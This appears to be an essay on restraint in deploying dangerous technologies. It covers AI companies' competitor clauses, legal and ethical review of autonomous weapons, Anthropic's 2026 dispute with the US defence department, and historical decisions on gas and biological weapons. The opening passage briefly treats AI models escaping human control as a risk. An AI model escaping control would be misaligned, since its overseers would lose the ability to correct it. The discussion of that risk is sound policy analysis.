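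If every company has a competitor clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. How much harm this does depends on the type of danger. A criminal who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second model with the same abilities. But each additional model adds its own risk of loss of control. If two models each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is therefore the most important part of its clause, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

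In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the slowdown depended on others. His proposal is closer to Fermi and Rabi's conditional pledge than to the majority's promise never to build the hydrogen bomb.

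Opponents reply that restraint would favour China. At its strongest, the objection is that American companies could coordinate a slowdown under American law while Chinese developers kept going, and an authoritarian government might then gain a technology that let it dominate other countries. That outcome would be hard to reverse. The objection applies fully to a slowdown in the United States alone, but much less to an agreement that included China. It also doesn't justify one American company rushing a release to beat another.

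Saunders fears an authoritarian state developing dangerous AI, but he is more afraid of both sides escalating and cutting corners on safety. He would accept the argument about China only from people who had checked it against facts, such as how quickly Chinese firms are building data centres, and not from people with only a vague sense that China might be ahead. He also notes that a competitor may be close behind only because it copies the leader, in which case it would slow down when the leader did and could not easily overtake. He argues that trying diplomacy has few downsides compared with racing, even if diplomacy will probably fail.

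## Legal review of new weapons and its distance from ethical review

Most governments have promised by treaty to review the legality of a new weapon before they adopt it. This requirement, in Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, makes no exception for arms races. A state can meet it and still deploy a weapon it shouldn't. This is most likely where the law has few specific rules, as with autonomous weapons.

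### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. The state may not field a weapon whose use would be prohibited in all circumstances, but it may field one prohibited only in some, with restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. Burning people would cause unnecessary suffering, but burning an empty building would not, so the reviewer should approve the weapon only for use against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

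More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but both review weapons as a matter of policy. Some lawyers think customary law also requires them to do so. A rule becomes customary law, and binds nearly every state, when states generally follow it out of a sense of obligation. The evidence for such a custom is weak, since few states are known to hold reviews and the United States expressly denies that the custom exists. Buchan argues instead that all states must "ensure respect" for the laws of war, which they can hardly do without checking a weapon before they field it. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it begins later and covers only the laws of war.

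The protocol doesn't define its key terms. Lawyers generally take a weapon to be an instrument for attacking people or objects, including any sensors and software integral to the attack. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects an army's ability to attack. A method is a general way of using either, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms.

These distinctions matter for AI that recommends targets but doesn't fire. According to press reports, Israel's Lavender system marked suspected members of armed groups in Gaza for bombing, while human officers made the final decisions. Buchan classifies Lavender as a means of warfare, which a party to the protocol would have to review. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an American program that ranked targets for human analysts could go without legal review unless lawyers considered it an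 integral part of a weapon.

Reviewers first check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon, and the treaty's exact wording can decide the result. In 1915, for example, German officials read the Hague ban on gas projectiles as allowing them to release gas from cylinders. Reviewers then apply general rules. A weapon must not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, meaning harm beyond what its military purpose requires. It also must not be indiscriminate, as it would be if nobody could aim it at a specific military target.

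The Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague conference of 1899, might add a third step. Where no treaty applies, it leaves people protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If the last two are independent tests, a legal reviewer has to ask something close to an ethical question. Two judges of the International Court of Justice took roughly this view in dissenting from its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Buchan replies that states don't treat the clause that way in practice, and that it only helps lawyers interpret other rules. Treating public conscience as a test also requires a way to measure it, and lawyers have not agreed on one.

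### An imaginary drone under review

Suppose a party to the protocol wants to buy a drone from a foreign manufacturer. The drone circles an area for forty minutes, searches for artillery by shape and heat, and dives on whatever it identifies as a gun, without anyone confirming the target.

The buyer's lawyers first establish that Article 36 applies because the drone is a weapon and is new to this army, even if another army has used it for years. They can't rely on the manufacturer's assurances or a foreign government's review, because every state that buys a weapon must examine it for itself.

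The reviewers find no treaty that bans autonomous weapons as such. The warhead scatters steel fragments that wound soldiers as an ordinary shell does, so it passes the test of unnecessary suffering. A 1980 protocol would forbid the warhead if its fragments were plastic and X-rays could not detect them in a wound.

Whether the drone is indiscriminate depends on how it performs. In tests over farmland, none of its 600 dives were at civilian vehicles. In a mock town, 48 of its 600 dives (8 percent) were at civilian vehicles, mostly lorries carrying pipes. The law sets no percentage at which an inaccurate weapon becomes indiscriminate, but the lawyers would find it hard to approve the drone for use in towns.

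Even the result over farmland doesn't rule out a harmful error rate. If the true error rate were 0.5 percent, the drone would still complete 600 dives without an error about one time in twenty. With that error rate, an army that used 5,000 of these drones would hit about 25 civilian vehicles.

The lawyers cannot answer some questions before the battle. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the drone cannot detect that a gun is next to a clinic or that the gun's crew is trying to surrender. The lawyers therefore approve the drone on the condition that the army uses it only over open country, a commander first checks the area for civilians, and an operator watches the video and can call off the attack.

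This review would be careful and useful. But as Buchan notes, Article 36 doesn't require an ethical review, so nobody has had to ask whether the army needs the drone, whether a person should make each decision to kill, or what will happen when the enemy copies the design.

### Who holds reviews, and what becomes public

Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan cites. Others may do so secretly, but he thinks many parties to the protocol probably ignore the obligation. The protocol doesn't require a standing committee, and a single official can carry out the review.

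States usually keep the results of legal reviews secret, because a weapon's test data would also show an enemy its weaknesses. The public would therefore not normally learn that lawyers had rejected a weapon. If few rejections are known, reviewers may be lenient, or designers may drop unlawful ideas early because they expect a review, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Some states have begun to publish their review procedures, including Australia, which released a guide in 2024. A published procedure does not show whether anyone has followed it. France has proposed that states exchange information and agree on best practices.

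One review that became public, a 1988 US Army legal memorandum, approved the use of lasers against enemy soldiers. It concluded that the lasers would not cause unnecessary suffering, even though they could blind soldiers permanently. A serious argument for this conclusion is that the law allows soldiers to kill an enemy combatant, so it seems odd to forbid them to blind him. The opposing argument is that a soldier might escape or recover from many injuries, whereas a weapon designed to blind would disable large numbers of people for life and give an army little that it couldn't achieve in other ways.

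The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against the weapons. In 1995 the American defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and weeks later an international conference banned them. The army's lawyer may have read the law of 1988 correctly. He had answered a legal question, and people outside the review then persuaded governments to change the law. If the campaigners had treated his approval as final, armies might have fielded the lasers.

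### When a weapon changes after its review

A shell stays more or less the same between its review and its use, but a weapon's software may change every week. Suppose the manufacturer of the imaginary drone retrains it on images from the front, and it becomes better at finding camouflaged guns. It may also have become worse at recognising farm machinery. The 600 dives over farmland tested the old software, so they can't show whether this has happened.

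Buchan thinks a modified weapon needs a new review only if the change is material. Reprogramming defensive software to pursue an attacker into the attacker's own network would be material, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. He rejects the view that AI weapons need continuous review, whereas Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

His rule works well for changes that engineers can describe. It is harder to apply to a retrained model, because nobody can tell from the code whether its behaviour has changed materially. An army would have to repeat the tests before its lawyers could decide whether to repeat the review. In practice, his rule therefore requires almost continuous testing, even if the lawyers are involved less often.

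A system that keeps learning in the field is a bigger problem, because it can change without anyone issuing an update. The simplest solution is to switch off learning before deployment, so that the army uses the system its lawyers examined. This puts the army at a disadvantage if the enemy adapts, because the weapon can't adjust.

Tests have other limits. Developers often can't explain why an AI system behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly luck. The system may have learned from unrepresentative data, or an enemy may fool it, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software takes it for a military vehicle. Buchan says technical experts must show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit its use to defence or to predictable surroundings, or require direct human control. If these restrictions aren't enough,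 the state can't deploy the weapon.

His main proposal is that legal reviews should inform commanders as well as ministries. If a reviewer knows that an armed vehicle identifies civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but not at high speed on rough ground, the reviewer should put this in a checklist for the officer who will use the vehicle. This would be a clear improvement, because the test results otherwise stay with people who will never have to decide whether to attack.

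Buchan also applies the proposal to an Israeli system called Where's Daddy?, which reportedly tracks people to their homes because they are easier to hit there. He thinks the review should warn commanders of the risk to civilians, require a careful estimate of the harm before each attack, and make commanders consider waiting or using a smaller bomb. A commander with three targets a day can consider each family, but with three hundred the checks would become a formality. These checks also don't settle whether an army should be looking for people in their homes at all.

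### The Pentagon's senior review and the French ethics committee

The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons, under Directive 3000.09, is in addition to the ordinary legal review. The 2023 text describes two approvals. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first. The same officials give the second, before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

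The senior officials check whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that engineers have tested the weapon realistically and that it fits the department's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and the ability to switch a system off. This review is broader than one under Article 36 because it covers responsibility and control as well as legality. But the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack, and the officials decide what counts as "appropriate". Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden missile attacks, to which a human would often react too slowly. The exemption is sensible for intercepting missiles, but it means that most autonomous weapons already in use did not go through the senior review.

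A directive is also only department policy. The secretary of defense can rewrite it without asking Congress, even if a company or ally relies on it as a safeguard.

France has a separate body for ethical questions, the Defence Ethics Committee, which defence minister Florence Parly created in January 2020 with 18 military and civilian members. The committee gives the minister non-binding opinions and leaves the legal review of weapons to others. Its first opinion, in 2020, dealt with "augmented" soldiers, whose abilities an army improves with drugs, implants or other technology. The committee accepted research on augmentation but set limits, including that soldiers must not lose their free will or control over the use of force. This opinion covered people whom a legal review tends to overlook, because Article 36 does little for soldiers whose own army might harm them.

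In an April 2021 opinion, the committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, partly because they would break the chain of command and weaken human responsibility for killing. It accepted partly autonomous weapons if a human commander kept control.

This is a true ethical review, since members could conclude that France should give up a weapon that no treaty bans. But Parly had already promised in 2019 that France would not let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies. The committee's opinion agreed with the minister's policy, so it is weak evidence that she would accept unwelcome advice. The committee also mostly judges kinds of technology, even though the imaginary drone shows how much depends on the details of one model.

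### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

Reviewers of autonomous weapons have to work with general rules because states have not agreed on specific ones. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which they added the ban on blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva was due to decide in November 2026 whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

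The talks ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding, as A News reported. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so each of the convention's 128 parties has a veto.

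The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one. They disagree mainly about whether two years matter. Armies are already using weapons with considerable autonomy in Ukraine and elsewhere, and once a weapon is in service, a ban is harder for its owner to accept. The ban on blinding lasers was easier to agree on because hardly anyone depended on them.

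Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block a text. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions succeeded this way. But the United States and Russia joined neither treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons that the main producers did not join would fail to cover many of the weapons that worry people most.

The disagreement extends to what the rules should require. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the American delegation rejected the term "human control" at a preparatory session in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The American phrase describes how well people should decide, but does not clearly require that they be able to stop the weapon. Varella, who works for a group that campaigns for a ban, sees the proposal as part of a wider hostility to limits on military AI. A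 more charitable reading is that American officials think existing law is adequate and that a vague new term could cause confusion. "Human control" does need a definition, but so do "good faith" and "care".

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over whether the law should be the only limit on its use of AI. The department had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in military operations since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit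 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from a court opinion.

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was largely technical. Amodei stated that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not yet exist. A safety reviewer might also object that the models were unreliable, but that objection would no longer apply if they became reliable. The objection to mass surveillance can't rest on reliability alone, because a government that could watch its citizens without error would threaten their freedom even more.

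The department wanted no restriction beyond the law. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who the department's suppliers were if not weapons developers. The refusal he described is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court opinion. If Anthropic did refuse ordinary weapons work, the department had a stronger reason to look for another supplier.

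Besides changing suppliers, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain on 27 February and 3 March, a label that normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record justifying the measures "slim".

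The military kept using Claude in its war with Iran, so critics can reasonably ask how dangerous the department thought the software was. The department could answer that removing it suddenly in wartime would have been more dangerous than keeping it, and that its officials had allowed up to 180 days for the removal.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different statutes:

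| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Set aside the first designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

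The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement in wartime. In September the majority held that the statute did not require malice by Anthropic. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. The judges also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after deployment.

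On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

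Whatever the full court decides, these cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. The San Francisco ruling concerned free speech and a procurement statute, and the Washington ruling concerned the secretary's authority. Neither court had to decide whether using Claude in an autonomous weapon would be right.

### Why "lawful" does not settle it

The best argument for the department is that elected governments, checked by courts and legislatures, should decide how to fight. A commander can't call a software company during a battle to ask whether its terms allow an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI selling to the military while keeping control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the department to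 end the contract, but it doesn't justify forbidding a parts manufacturer to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's best reply is that "lawful" rules out very little where governments haven't made rules. No treaty specifically bans fully autonomous weapons, and after the November conference none is likely before late 2028. The United States helped cause that delay, so the department was asking its supplier to accept the law as the only limit while its own government opposed new binding law. General rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, still apply, and a conscientious reviewer can derive substantial limits from them. But the department's own lawyers would apply those rules, mostly in secret.

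Legal and technical doubts can lead to the same restriction. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges treated the unpredictability of AI as a reason for the government to distrust Claude. One of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The judges worried that the model might not do what the military wanted, while Anthropic worried that it might kill the wrong people. Both worries come from the model's unpredictability, and according to Buchan, a legal reviewer who can't predict a system should restrict it, require human control or keep it off the battlefield. A strict legal review of a weapon that used Claude could therefore have ended with a restriction much like Anthropic's.

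This doesn't make Anthropic the right body to set the limit. Nobody elected its managers, they can change the terms, and they have customers and investors to consider. Reviewing its own releases doesn't give a company authority over how a country fights. One company's refusal also may not prevent the use. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to Varella, the agreement forbids using OpenAI's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where law and regulation don't require it, the department can remove the restriction by changing its own policy, without renegotiating the contract.

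The researchers Jessica Dorsey, Elke Schwarz and three colleagues argue, in an article that Varella cites, that companies cannot be the last arbiters against unreasonable government demands. The same doubt applies to a defence ministry, which wants the weapon, holds the secret evidence and would itself judge how urgent its need is. Congress could pass a law imposing both of Anthropic's restrictions, or different ones, on the department and every supplier. It would have to debate them publicly, and a supplier could no longer win a contract by offering fewer limits. But legislation is slow, and Congress might choose weak rules or none. Until it acts, contracts and department policy will settle most of these questions, and the people who might be killed or watched have no part in writing either.

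## Decisions not to deploy

A government may decline to use a weapon that its lawyers would allow, either because it thinks using the weapon would be wrong or because it thinks the weapon wouldn't help. The refusal was moral if the government would still have refused a weapon that promised a clear advantage. Otherwise it was a military judgement, and it will probably last only until the weapon improves or the war goes badly.

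### Gas at Ypres

On 22 April 1915 German troops released poison gas from cylinders against French lines near Ypres in Belgium. Erich von Falkenhayn, chief of the German general staff, had decided to use it. His armies were short of shells and stuck in trenches, and the chemist Fritz Haber had offered him a weapon that needed no guns. Several army commanders were unwilling to try it, but Duke Albrecht of Württemberg, whose army faced Ypres, agreed.

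Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the neighbouring army, objected that gas was distasteful and a mistake. The wind there usually blows from the west, so once the enemy copied the method, they could use it more often than the Germans. General Karl von Einem wrote to his wife that gas would cause a scandal and that war no longer had anything to do with chivalry.

General Berthold von Deimling, whose corps was preparing the attack, recalled being repelled by the idea of poisoning the enemy like rats. He wrote that he put his doubts aside because capturing Ypres might decide the campaign. He published this account in 1930, after becoming a pacifist, and may have exaggerated how troubled he had been.

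In the 1899 Hague declaration, Germany agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. German officials argued that a gas cylinder is not a projectile. The word "sole" allowed another way around the ban, because a shell that also contained explosive had a second object. Both readings fit the text but defeat its purpose. They also leave out the Hague regulations of 1907, which banned poison in war however an army delivered it.

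The attack opened a gap several kilometres wide, but Falkenhayn had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. The International Churchill Society notes that the Allies retaliated in kind. Rupprecht had warned of this, and it happened within five months.

### Lord Dundonald's secret plans

In 1811 and 1812, the British naval officer Thomas Cochrane, later Lord Dundonald, proposed attacking fortified harbours with explosion ships and suffocating fumes. The government declined, and he promised to keep the plans secret. He kept that promise even while commanding the navies of Chile, Brazil and Greece.

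When he offered the plans again in 1846, the government referred them to three officers, Thomas Hastings, John Burgoyne and James Colquhoun. In their report of January 1847, they were willing to assume that the plans were as destructive as he claimed, but gave two reasons for rejecting them. Britain couldn't keep the method to itself, because using it once would reveal how it worked. And two of the three plans would not accord with "the feelings and principles of civilised warfare". They saw no such objection to the third, a smokescreen to hide an attacking force, and recommended keeping the other two secret.

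This formal review rejected the weapon partly on moral grounds while accepting that it might work. But the officers' strategic reason might have been enough by itself, since Britain, as the world's strongest naval power, had the most to lose from a cheap way to destroy ships and harbours. Britain was also not fighting a major war in 1846, so it gave up little by refusing.

During the Crimean War, an Admiralty committee rejected the plans again in 1854, this time mostly because it doubted they would work. In May 1855 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told the House of Commons that the government had consulted scientists including Michael Faraday and Lyon Playfair. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he questioned whether discussing the plans at that time had any advantage. Playfair had no qualms about such weapons and had proposed a poison shell of his own, which the military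 authorities rejected as no better than poisoning wells.

By August 1855 the siege of Sevastopol had lasted ten months. Palmerston wrote to his war secretary that they should let Dundonald try his plan. He reasoned that success would save British and French lives, and that if the plan failed, most of the ridicule would fall on Dundonald. The city fell in September before anyone could carry it out. The officers of 1847 had not changed their minds, but their advice didn't bind a later government that was losing men in a siege.

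### Churchill's study of gas

Britain had promised in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use gas first. In a September 1940 minute, quoted in the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940), Winston Churchill directed that "we should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The policy was less firm than it sounds. That April, according to The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*, British staff officers had warned that it might change "when the gloves are really off". In June, General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas on German troops if they landed in Britain. One of his own officers replied that if Britain did this, some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. The government nevertheless prepared to use gas against an invasion.

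In July 1944 German flying bombs were hitting London, and Churchill expected larger rockets to follow. On 6 July he asked for a study of whether using poison gas on Germany would be worthwhile. He thought moral objections were absurd, since both sides had used gas in the previous war, and compared the change in attitudes to a change in fashion. But he wanted to use gas only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year.

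The military planners left out all moral considerations and still concluded in their 26 July report that starting gas warfare would be counterproductive, according to *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013). Gas might have helped at first in Normandy, but it would then have slowed the Allied advance. It was expected to achieve less against German cities than the explosive and incendiary bombs it would replace. Germany would also have retaliated.

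The Chiefs of Staff conceded that Britain could drop far more gas on Germany than Germany could on Britain. But they thought the Nazi authorities could control their own population during a gas attack, whereas the British public was "in no such inarticulate condition". Churchill replied that he was not convinced, but he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

*Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* corrects a later claim that Churchill had wanted to use anthrax. He had asked only about gas. The planners did consider a biological weapon, but it was not ready. If it had been ready, they might have reached a different conclusion, because nothing in their instructions would have ruled it out.

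The refusal was on military grounds, although the moral norm against gas affected the military calculation. Churchill counted "the parsons" as opponents he would have to overcome, and the chiefs worried that the public could protest.

Germany's restraint shows even more clearly that not using a weapon is poor evidence of moral scruples. The Nazis murdered Jews with gas but did not use it in battle, which *Churchill and Gas Warfare* attributes to fear of retaliation. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too, and told their leaders so.

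### The American review of 1969

By 1969 the United States had been developing biological weapons for more than 25 years, and the Vietnam War had increased public criticism of them. On 30 April Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for a review because he expected the criticism to grow. The biologist Matthew Meselson also sent studies to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser and his former Harvard colleague, arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001).

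Kissinger ordered the review, NSSM 59, on 28 May. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that the Defense Department delivered its part late and that Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October. President Nixon announced the result on 25 November, nearly seven months after Laird's request. The programme was already partly on hold, because officials had stopped replacing decayed biological agents until the review was over.

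A summary by the National Security Council staff set out four options:

| Option | Support | Staff's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Unacceptable political cost and no offsetting military advantage |
| Keep only agents meant to incapacitate | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs | High political cost; perhaps useful for striking first at an unprepared "third world" enemy |
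| Research for attack and defence | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs | High political cost and doubtful value in an attack |
| Research for defence only | Defense secretary's office and all agencies except the Joint Chiefs | Enough to meet the threat |

Giving up the weapons was therefore an option from the start, which it never was for the committees of 1945. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the minutes of a preparatory session on 30 October, records Kissinger asking whether the United States would refuse on moral grounds to use biological weapons first, even if it could conceal the attack. Ronald Spiers of the State Department said he could imagine using them first, but only when the country would also be using nuclear weapons. Kissinger then asked why the country would need both, which moved the discussion from whether a secret biological attack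 would be wrong to whether it would be redundant.

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the final meeting on 18 November, which lasted an hour and 43 minutes. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that the programme was a cheap deterrent at $7 million a year and that nobody could verify what the Soviets had. The production plant could start work within 30 days but would need two to three years to reopen if the government closed it, which was a reasonable warning that a refusal may be slow to reverse.

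Laird replied that biological weapons did not deter anyone. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, pointed out that a retaliatory attack might take weeks to have any effect and that nobody knew how the disease would spread. Even Wheeler, the main defender of biological weapons, said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear response, and that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

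Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and limited research to defence. Wampler is wrong that Nixon also ended the offensive chemical programme. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

That difference is the best evidence that military value decided the matter. Many people objected to chemical and biological weapons on the same moral grounds, and both were reviewed at the same time by the same officials, who gave up the weapons the military hardly wanted and kept the ones it valued. Moral opinion still mattered because it made weapons politically difficult to keep, and Laird told Kissinger the day before the meeting that nobody could support biological warfare. But moral opinion prevailed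 where the military case for keeping the weapons was weak.

*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, objects that Nixon ended the work just as it had finally succeeded, so it seems odd to call the weapons useless. But even effective biological weapons added little for the United States, which could already destroy cities with nuclear weapons. Vannoy, the admiral who represented the Joint Chiefs at the October session, agreed that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians. Everyone there also agreed that a country could acquire them before nuclear ones. A nuclear power therefore had a selfish reason to discredit them, much as Britain had reason to keep Dundonald's plans secret. A poorer country might have made a different decision.

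In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had violated Nixon's ban by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins. The decision itself contained another ambiguity, because it allowed whatever offensive research was necessary for defence. Vannoy had argued that nobody could test defences without offensive weapons, so an outsider would have trouble telling a defensive programme from a concealed offensive one.

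### The Soviet programme after 1972

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of biological weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, as part of this effort. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

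Critics can fairly say that Wheeler had warned about this. The United States gave up its biological weapons and signed a treaty with no inspection system, while its main rival built an arsenal the Americans could not match. American officials had known the risk. Vannoy had said that without on-site inspections they could not tell whether another country was producing biological weapons.

But the case for renouncing biological weapons in 1969 did not depend on the Soviets doing the same. If the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, just as Truman's advisers on the hydrogen bomb had relied on the atomic stockpile. If they attacked secretly, American biological weapons would not have helped, because nobody would have known whom to retaliate against. To show that the renunciation was a mistake, a critic needs evidence that keeping the American programme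 would have deterred the Soviet one or made it smaller. This is doubtful, because the Soviets had worked on biological weapons while the American programme was running.

Wampler suggests that the revelations about the CIA's stock were probably one motive for the Soviet programme. They can't have caused its initial expansion, because the Senate hearings came in 1975, after Biopreparat was founded. But they may have confirmed Soviet suspicions that the Americans were cheating too. Better verification of the American renunciation might have weakened those suspicions, although Soviet leaders might have ignored the evidence.

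The mistake was to rely on the treaty without a way to check compliance. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after a scientist defected in 1989. They could have put more effort into intelligence and medical defences without resuming production. The Soviet case therefore supports giving up a weapon a country doesn't need, but not assuming that a rival has done the same.

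### What the refusals had in common

| Case | Military value, as officials judged it | Time available | Consulted | Fear of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres, 1915: used | Might break the deadlock | A few months, in wartime | Chemists and army commanders | Rupprecht raised it, but Falkenhayn went ahead |
| Dundonald's plans, 1846–47: refused | Possibly very high | No urgent deadline | Three officers | Rivals would copy the method |
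| Gas, 1944: refused | Harmful on balance | 20 days, in wartime | Military planners and commanders | Strong, especially for civilians |
| Biological weapons, 1969: refused | Low for a nuclear power | Nearly seven months | Defence, diplomatic, intelligence and scientific officials | Little, because nuclear weapons were the main deterrent |

Refusing to deploy did not require a long review or wide consultation. Churchill's planners took less than three weeks, and the 1847 review involved only three officers. Fear of retaliation contributed to both refusals. Rupprecht's equally sound warning of retaliation in 1915 did not stop Falkenhayn, because he wanted a way out of a deadlock and had asked nobody to work out what would happen once the enemy had gas.

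In all three refusals, the government had another way to get what it wanted. Britain in 1847 had its navy, the Allies in 1944 were already winning with other weapons, and Nixon had a nuclear arsenal. Falkenhayn at Ypres and Palmerston at Sevastopol faced stalemates, and both were willing to try the new weapon. So few cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that reviewers who want a refusal to last should look for an alternative as well as make the moral case. A moral objection can also help by making a weapon politically difficult to use before a crisis makes it attractive.

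### Valuable technologies that nobody pursued

All of these cases concern weapons, and an enemy can retaliate against their use. Katja Grace, a researcher who founded the group AI Impacts, considered a wider range of technologies in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, where she responded to the claim that people never hold back from a valuable technology. Her examples of restraint include human cloning, genetic modification of humans, geoengineering, nuclear power and some medical research. She also lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but adds that these may not be useful.

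Her examples are enough to refute the word "never". Human cloning is the most interesting, because many countries have avoided it without a global treaty and without fear that a rival would retaliate. But she compiled an informal list, not a systematic sample, and did not count the technologies that people pursued despite objections, so the list can't show how often restraint succeeds.

A company may also be less tempted to use a technology than the technology's value to society suggests. During the covid pandemic, companies might have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers. An earlier vaccine could have saved many thousands of lives, but most of that benefit would have gone to the public rather than the company that took the risk. An AI company can sell access to a new model and keep much of the revenue, so it may find it harder to decide against deploying it.

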